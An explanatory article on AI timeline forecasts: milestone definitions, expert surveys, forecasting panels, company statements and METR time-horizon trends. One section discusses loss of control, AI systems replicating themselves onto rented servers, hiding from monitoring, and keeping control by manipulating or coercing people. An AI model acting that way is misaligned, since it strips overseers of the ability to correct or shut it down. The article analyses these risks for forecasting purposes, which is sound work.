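# Timelines for superintelligent AI and for AI operating independently of human control

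## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some stated milestone. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, though in conversation people usually give a single year. Two kinds of milestone get most of the attention. One is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", including the design of better machines. The other is independence from people, meaning AI that acts without human permission or no longer needs human labour to keep going. The two milestones can arrive in either order, possibly years apart, but people tend to treat them as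 one because a machine that outthinks its makers would presumably be hard to control. Much of the apparent disagreement about dates is about which milestone is being forecast.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, provides the most detailed set of capability milestones in its quantitative *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) defines this milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under the 2025 definition, the work had to go as fast with only AI coders, using 5% of the company's computing power, as it would with human coders and no AI.

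Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill too, at the level of the best people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project also describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports, because a team of humans and AIs might still outperform either group alone.

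A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, not only AI research. As a concrete measure, the AI Futures Project says a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power, so the first TED-AI could need too much computing power to replace everyone whose job it can do.

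Artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes last, and "much better than the best humans" gets a formula. Let $s$ be a position on the scale of human skill at some task, in standard deviations from the median professional. Then an ASI satisfies

$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}}).$$

If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, the ASI is 12 above it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in $10^{32}$ would be that good, so no one could realistically check the definition by finding a comparable human. The definition puts "a lot better" into a form that a computer model can use.

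Others define superintelligence differently. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They suggest picturing tens of thousands of specialists who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They say a system that only matches experts would "arguably" already be a form of superintelligence, though it would not meet their own standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, applies the word even more loosely, to a SAR. So "superintelligence" can mean anything from an AI that does AI research to one that outperforms an entire scientific field.

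Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary widely. Genewein and colleagues use the term for AI that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the forecast tables of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AGI means TED-AI, a far higher standard than the median human. By early 2026, some commentators were arguing that AGI had already arrived while others were still forecasting it for the 2030s, and they could both be right because their definitions differ so much.

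The long-running AI Impacts survey of AI researchers uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike the definition of TED-AI, this one includes cost and covers physical work. The survey team also asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable. Respondents have answered the two questions differently, even though they sound nearly equivalent.

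The definition of a term can change from one forecast to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) introduced the SAR in *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside *AI 2027*. It had to do the job of the best human researcher at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. By December 2025 the group had dropped both multipliers, which made the definition easier to meet. A SAR forecast made in April 2025 therefore refers to a different milestone than one made in November 2026.

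### What a threshold does to a date

Ajeya Cotra edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Cotra defines "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and examines the effect of changing it.

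In every major industry to date, removing the people would stop all output, because machines such as tractors do not run on their own. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which AIs could keep up some output without humans, however little. Parity is a stricter standard, met when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans would. Supremacy is stricter still and is met when removing the humans would speed the work up, as it does in chess, where a human partner hinders the AI. Cotra's 25% figure is slightly stricter than parity.

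When she wrote this, she guessed that AI research would take another couple of years to get from adequacy to parity, and up to one more to reach supremacy. The loosest and tightest readings of "AI can do AI research by itself" are therefore about three years apart, even if her beliefs about AI stay the same. If adequacy were two years off, supremacy would be about five years off. She writes that a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast" when the milestone is only a few years away. Adequacy might also pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

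In these terms, the AC is parity for coding. The SAR is a harder form of parity, because the comparison is with the best human researchers in the world. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a different kind of threshold, from the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. This threshold may be met well before adequacy, because progress could double in speed while every human researcher remained indispensable.

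### Acting without permission and not needing people

"Independent of human control" can mean either that an AI system does things its operators did not authorise and would have stopped, or that it no longer needs people to keep running.

The extreme case of acting without permission is loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* and the International AI Safety Report define it in nearly this way, and the latter describes systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares that with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which control is lost when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify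 or shut down a model. The code does not specify whether they could regain that ability.

A probability of "loss of control by 2030" could refer to very different outcomes, because definitions of the term vary. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 defines it broadly. As the Institute for Security and Technology paraphrases the bill, a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that definition covers things that already happen. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, extracts 12 concrete scenarios and sorts outcomes by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of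 control is human extinction.

How control is lost also matters to a forecast. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines oversight, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight. Some writers imagine a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory, and others a dependence that builds up over years. Gradual loss is very difficult to forecast because it may not happen on any particular day.

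Autonomous replication is a narrower concept, in which an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself without human help. People often picture this when they talk of AI "escaping". It could lead to loss of control, but it need not, since people might find the copies and switch them off. Copies on stolen servers would also still depend on a power grid that people maintain.

Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to keep themselves running and growing if all human labour stopped. In an earlier post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines it as the point at which AIs would keep multiplying indefinitely even if all humans died overnight. They would have to repair the power supply and eventually replace the chips, which would require robots that can mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch circuits into the wafers. The milestone is not reached while people still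 build and maintain the power stations, even if AI capable of running all this exists. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she also describes weaker versions, based on how many people a given population of AIs would still need and whether those people would have to be experts or could simply follow the AIs' directions.

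Either kind of independence could come before superintelligence. An AI could be skilled at copying files, renting servers and hiding from monitoring while remaining mediocre at much else. People could also lose control passively, through inattention, to an AI with no superhuman skills. Self-sufficiency requires much more, but a large population of expert-level AIs with enough robots might achieve it before superintelligence, particularly if superintelligence is defined as outperforming whole research fields.

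The reverse order is equally conceivable. A superintelligence might exist only as software in a few data centres, with people doing all the physical work, and it might also follow instructions. One or both kinds of AI may never arrive, since people could keep essential physical jobs, by law or by preference, and safeguards could hold. Apollo Research is doubtful about the safeguards. It argues that once an advanced system has the abilities and permissions to cause a disaster, every later change to it or its surroundings is "another roll of the dice", and that no complex technology has yet been free of unknown failures. This is a decent argument that the risk persists, but it doesn't show how large the risk is in any given year.

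Either kind can also occur without the other. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in charge while still relying on people for key physical tasks, using manipulation or coercion to get the work done. AI systems running an economy that no longer needed human workers could still obey people. The two are most firmly linked in the case of extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also end themselves.

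### Point of no return and visible takeover

Mowshowitz lists several more dates that people confuse, including the point of no return, when human decisions can for practical purposes no longer change the outcome, and visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge. The second may come long after the first. Copies of a system might already be too widespread to remove, or institutions too reliant on it to switch it off, while governments and companies carry on as usual and believe they are making the decisions. Forecasts of the point of no return are hard to score because people might recognise it only in hindsight.

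Even careful forecasters sometimes conflate these dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the past AGI medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. It lists his median in November 2020 as 2030, but Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he saw about a 50% chance of "the point of no return" by 2030.

### How to read a timeline

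Forecasters usually state a timeline as a cumulative probability, which is the chance that the milestone will be reached by a given date.

| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 8% | 63% |
| 6 | 7% | 70% |
| 7 to 15 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

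The modal year, the single most likely one, is year 2. The median, the date by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in year 4. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. Most AI timelines have this shape. A forecaster with this distribution could truthfully call year 2 the most likely year and still give a 70% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

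A median date also moves later as time passes without the milestone. Suppose years 1 and 2 go by without it, which rules out 30% of the original probability. The new median is the point that splits the remaining 70% in half. Adding half of that, 35%, to the 30% already ruled out gives 65%, which the original forecast reaches in year 6. The median is now two years later, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone did not come in the first two years.

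News reports have confused different kinds of forecast dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which was a modal (most likely) year; Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. When the AI Futures Project released its new model that December, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project pointed out that they had also mistaken the website's default display for Kokotajlo's view, although it used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The display showed the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of simulated runs. The forecasters' "all-things-considered" dates differ from both because the forecasters adjust the model's output for whatever they think it leaves out.

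Lifland and colleagues give their SAR forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and many other forecasters make the same assumption, often without stating it. Allowing for a slowdown can lower the probability a lot. For example, if a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 45%. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause in frontier AI development in the same post. If governments or companies did pause and the date passed without the milestone, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

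## What researchers, forecasters and company leaders say when asked

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence. The median answer, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later a much larger group of researchers put the 50% date at 2047. The agreement looks like coincidence, because the 50% date had moved to 2061 in between, and the later group put full automation in the 22nd century when asked a slightly different question.

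### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues, asking nearly the same questions each time. It published the results of the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the main account of the third and largest round, conducted in October 2023.

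| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and the simplest explanation is that it surprised researchers as much as everyone else. Grace and colleagues also reported an average forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, though that figure depends heavily on how they averaged the answers.

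AI Impacts explained in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that respondents had to assume scientific work would continue "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts are therefore also conditional, though newspapers rarely mention the condition. A world war would clearly violate it, but it is less clear whether a government-ordered pause would.

A fourth survey, from December 2024, drew answers from 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts headlined the results "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 estimate is therefore probably later than researchers now expect, and even the newer answers are two years old.

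Voluntary surveys can be skewed by who chooses to respond. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have left in irritation once they saw the questions, but this figure doesn't cover those who never began. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both effects would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

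HLMI is also not superintelligence, and the surveys provide less information about how long it would take to get from one to the other. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. The same survey described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. About 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. A typical respondent in 2016 would therefore have expected superintelligence some years after 2061, possibly decades.

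### Every task and every occupation

The dates in the last two columns of the table are far apart, though they ought to be close. HLMI requires machines that can do every task. The other question, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor", asks when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be similar. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because that question doesn't require anyone to have built the machines. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2116 for occupations, 69 years later than for tasks. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

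*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests two explanations. Respondents may picture a world in which AI does everything better but people still work as, for example, priests. That belief would be sensible, but it concerns what society will choose, and AI Impacts had asked what would be feasible. Alternatively, respondents may not have been thinking very carefully. Other answers in the same data partly support this. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043, and a 30% chance of HLMI by the same date. HLMI would do every task better than people, including AI research, so the second number should not be larger than the first.

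Answers also depend on how the question is asked, even for the same milestone, which suggests that respondents don't have settled beliefs about the date. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 2043, twenty years away. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked how likely HLMI was by each one. Their median reached 50% only at 2063, forty years away.

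Advanced AI is perhaps too far from daily research for people to have a date for it already in mind. They come up with one when asked, and their answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. This doesn't make the later date right. A respondent who thinks about surgeons and plumbers may be remembering real obstacles that are easy to miss in the phrase "every task", or may be failing to take the premise seriously. But the gap between the dates is too large to quote 2047 as the considered opinion of the field, give or take a few years.

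### Averaging thousands of answers

Each respondent gave three points, each a year and a probability. To get one curve from thousands of these responses, an analyst has to draw a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, redid both steps on the 2023 data to see how much the resulting curve depended on them.

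Errors in fitting curves to respondents' answers hardly changed the result across the whole sample. AI Impacts had used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that can pass through two of a person's three points but not always the third. For one respondent, this turned a 90% chance into 99.98%.

How the forecasts are combined matters much more. AI Impacts took the mean probability for each year. Suppose that two people in ten give a 90% chance of HLMI by 2031 and the other eight give 2%. The mean is 19.6%, while the median is 2%. The real data are skewed in this way in the early years, which is how the published curve reaches 20% by 2031. In the late years, a minority who give almost no chance at any date pull the mean down instead. For the automation of all occupations, the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

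A few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, so the mean is not useful. The mean answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 1,310 years, and for the automation of all occupations it was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski's own version, which takes medians and merges the task and occupation questions into one, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047 or 2073, depending on choices that most readers don't hear about. He found that news and other reports had used the earlier, task-based figure far more often than the occupation figure, though AI Impacts gives them equal prominence.

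Replacing 2047 with 2073 would not fix the problem, because nobody answered the merged question and averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make them consistent. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean here. He is much surer that the spread should be shown. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. On occupations, by 2080 or 2100, opinion splits into one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so no single number describes the group.

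### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has put monthly questions to a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, usually called LEAP. The panel includes computer scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, a sample of the public, and superforecasters, who are people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. Returning to the same people is an advantage over AI Impacts' method because changes in the answers reflect changes of mind rather than a different sample.

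*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This standard is close to that for a TED-AI, but the comparison is with a very good professional rather than a top expert. The definition leaves out robots and any system that a company keeps for its own use. Because of the second exclusion, the date for AGI could fall some time after the capability first exists.

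The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%, as did superforecasters. If this happens, the median expert's central estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' central estimate was 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread. It holds only in the 80% of cases where agreement comes at all this century. Multiplying through gives

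$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

or a 40% chance by 2050, and about 20% by 2039. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians that may come from different people.) The panel's experts were thus more sceptical in spring 2026 than the usual summary of their forecast suggests.

Experts and superforecasters did raise their expectations between mid-2025 and this wave, though only modestly given how much the technology changed in those nine months. On a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10, where 8 is electricity and 9 is agriculture, the average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

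The panel seems to have underestimated progress on nearer-term questions. In the same wave, the median expert expected METR's time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The panel had also underestimated scores on a programming benchmark a few months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. These results make the panel's caution harder to rely on, but they don't prove that 2050 is too late, since software tests may miss much of what makes someone a good lawyer or manager.

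An argument over an earlier question shows that a survey's reported result can differ from what the survey asked. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

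An expected share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a one-in-four chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 25%, although only the second sees a real chance of upheaval. After criticism, apparently much of it from a blogger who writes as titotal, the institute changed the wording in both the paper and the post. They now report the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

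The AGI question in wave 8 is better designed because it concerns the probability of a definite event. But that event is an agreement among panelists, and if half of them have their own demanding definitions of general intelligence, or dislike the term, they might not agree until years after the system exists.

### Forecasters with a common definition

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has an often-quoted question on when AGI will arrive, with nearly 2,000 forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, in February 2026 the users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. To count as AGI for this question, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from written instructions, and score highly on both a broad exam and a set of programming problems.

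80,000 Hours fairly criticizes this definition as both too strict and too loose. Because it includes the model car task, a slow year in robotics could delay "AGI" even if AI were already doing most office work. But none of the four conditions requires working on a project for weeks or having an original scientific idea. A system could meet all of them and still be unable to do most remote jobs, so 2033 can't be used as a date for TED-AI, and certainly not for superintelligence.

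Several groups have used the same definition of AGI, so the differences among their answers can't come from what the term means.

| Forecasters | When they answered | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | 2048 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record | 2023 | about 2029 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 |

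Two decades separate the first row from the others. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and Samotsvety's own dates had been considerably later in 2022. Part of it is surely due to selection. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters, and people who forecast AI on Metaculus tend to think already that it is a big deal. Because knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it go together in these groups, their effects can't be cleanly separated. Skill at forecasting elections and wars over a year or two also may not carry over to a technology without precedent.

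Forecasters who entered a prediction survey on AI in 2025 gave a still earlier date. Their median for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They are also a more self-selected group, since many of them presumably entered because they follow this subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected such AI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the year's questions, so their accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe.

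Between early 2025 and early 2026, Metaculus users pushed back the dates by which they saw a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI by two years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes many experts doing the same and then reversing. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop"; two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Karpathy had changed his opinion of the current tools rather than a forecast date, but forecast dates then moved too. When many people revise their forecasts after the same product release, their revisions count as roughly one piece of evidence.

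### Companies' own dates

In January 2025, the heads of AI companies said that AGI would arrive within two to five years. By November 2026, the companies expected AI research to run without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation sometime between 2027 and 2028, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026). This Apollo Research report draws on the companies' own statements.

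The date of full handoff depends on companies' decisions as well as on AI's capabilities, and the companies have more say over it than anyone else. A company can remove the last human reviewer because its AI is better than the reviewer, or because waiting for the reviewer would let a rival get ahead. Removal for the second reason could come soon after what Cotra calls adequacy, years before AI that would make human researchers a hindrance. Full handoff in 2028 would therefore not imply superintelligence in 2028, but it would bring AI that acts without anyone's specific permission much closer.

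Company leaders are as well placed as anyone to know what the next models can do. 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though also too optimistic. They also have the clearest motive to exaggerate. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that, once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". An investor who believes this has reason to pay a very high price to back the leader now, so a forecast of short timelines is also a sales pitch.

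Events in 2026 suggest that marketing does not fully explain such claims. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but gives no year. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the laboratories will soon have AI that beats the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence.

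In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A chief executive might give such a warning partly because it advertises the product's power, or because rules written now could favor the firms already ahead. Those motives explain less well why more than a thousand employees, many of whom presumably hold shares in these companies, would ask for the means to slow the work down. More likely, many insiders sincerely expect automated research soon. They may still be wrong, since people who believe a technology is about to transform the world are the most likely to take a job building it, and they then spend their days among others who agree.

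Unease about the pace extends beyond those companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy and doesn't show when they expect superintelligence. A researcher could want a slowdown because they think superintelligence is two years away, or because they think it is twenty years away and society will need all that time to prepare.

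Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Defense One, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This is far earlier than any date in the surveys of researchers, but the two can't be compared directly, because "as soon as" gives an early possible date and the surveys' headline dates are medians. Someone could truthfully say "as soon as 2027" whether they gave that date a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

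## Extending measured capability trends

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do, plot the results against time and extend the line, instead of asking people for dates. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", while Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read far too much into it. Extending the line is much easier than saying what an AI at the end of it could do.

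### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR hires software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it, which keeps one very slow person from dominating. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

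$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes people and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, since $t = h$ gives a probability of one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, is shorter than $h$, sometimes much shorter. Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

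The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

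The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker, so an 8-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

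The endpoints alone suggest a slightly slower pace. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. METR changed its tasks in between, so this figure needn't match 3.6 exactly, but the decimal in 3.6 doesn't deserve much weight.

The doubling time seems more robust than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR could still have distorted the trend if it gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times would then understate the length of the long tasks. METR hasn't released the data needed to check this.

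Long tasks are also scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR is right to have added longer tasks, but this gets expensive quickly, because a single human attempt at a year-long task costs a year's salary. Well before horizons reach a year, most task lengths will be educated guesses.

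### A work-year of software

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2000}{27}\right) \approx 6.2.$$

| Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | autumn 2028 |
| 4.2 months | 26 months | early 2029 |
| 7 months | 43 months | mid-2030 |

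The projected date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the fast rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Requiring 80% reliability adds a delay of about the same length. The Mythos preview's horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 is 9.3 doublings short of 2,000 hours, which the fast rate would reach in early 2029.

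An AI with a work-year horizon would complete about half of the well-specified, automatically checkable software projects that take a newcomer a year. Such a system would very likely be at or near the Automated Coder milestone. Its software horizon would be weaker evidence that it was near TED-AI, which must also master other fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind, which is three years at the fast rate and nearly six at the slow one.

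The time-horizon scale does not extend to superintelligence. It ranks tasks by how long skilled people take to finish them, so it cannot include tasks that no person could finish. An AI could succeed at every task on the list and still be only about as good as the people METR timed. An AI with a long time horizon could more plausibly lead to superintelligence indirectly, by speeding up AI research. The models of that process use time horizons as an input.

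### Whether progress is speeding up

All these dates assume that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but its slope has already changed once. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared the time horizon with three other measures to test whether the change was real.

One was the group's own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. Any single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Combining benchmarks gets around this with the kind of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version Epoch AI sets out for its mathematics index, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

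$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty, $a_j$ how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

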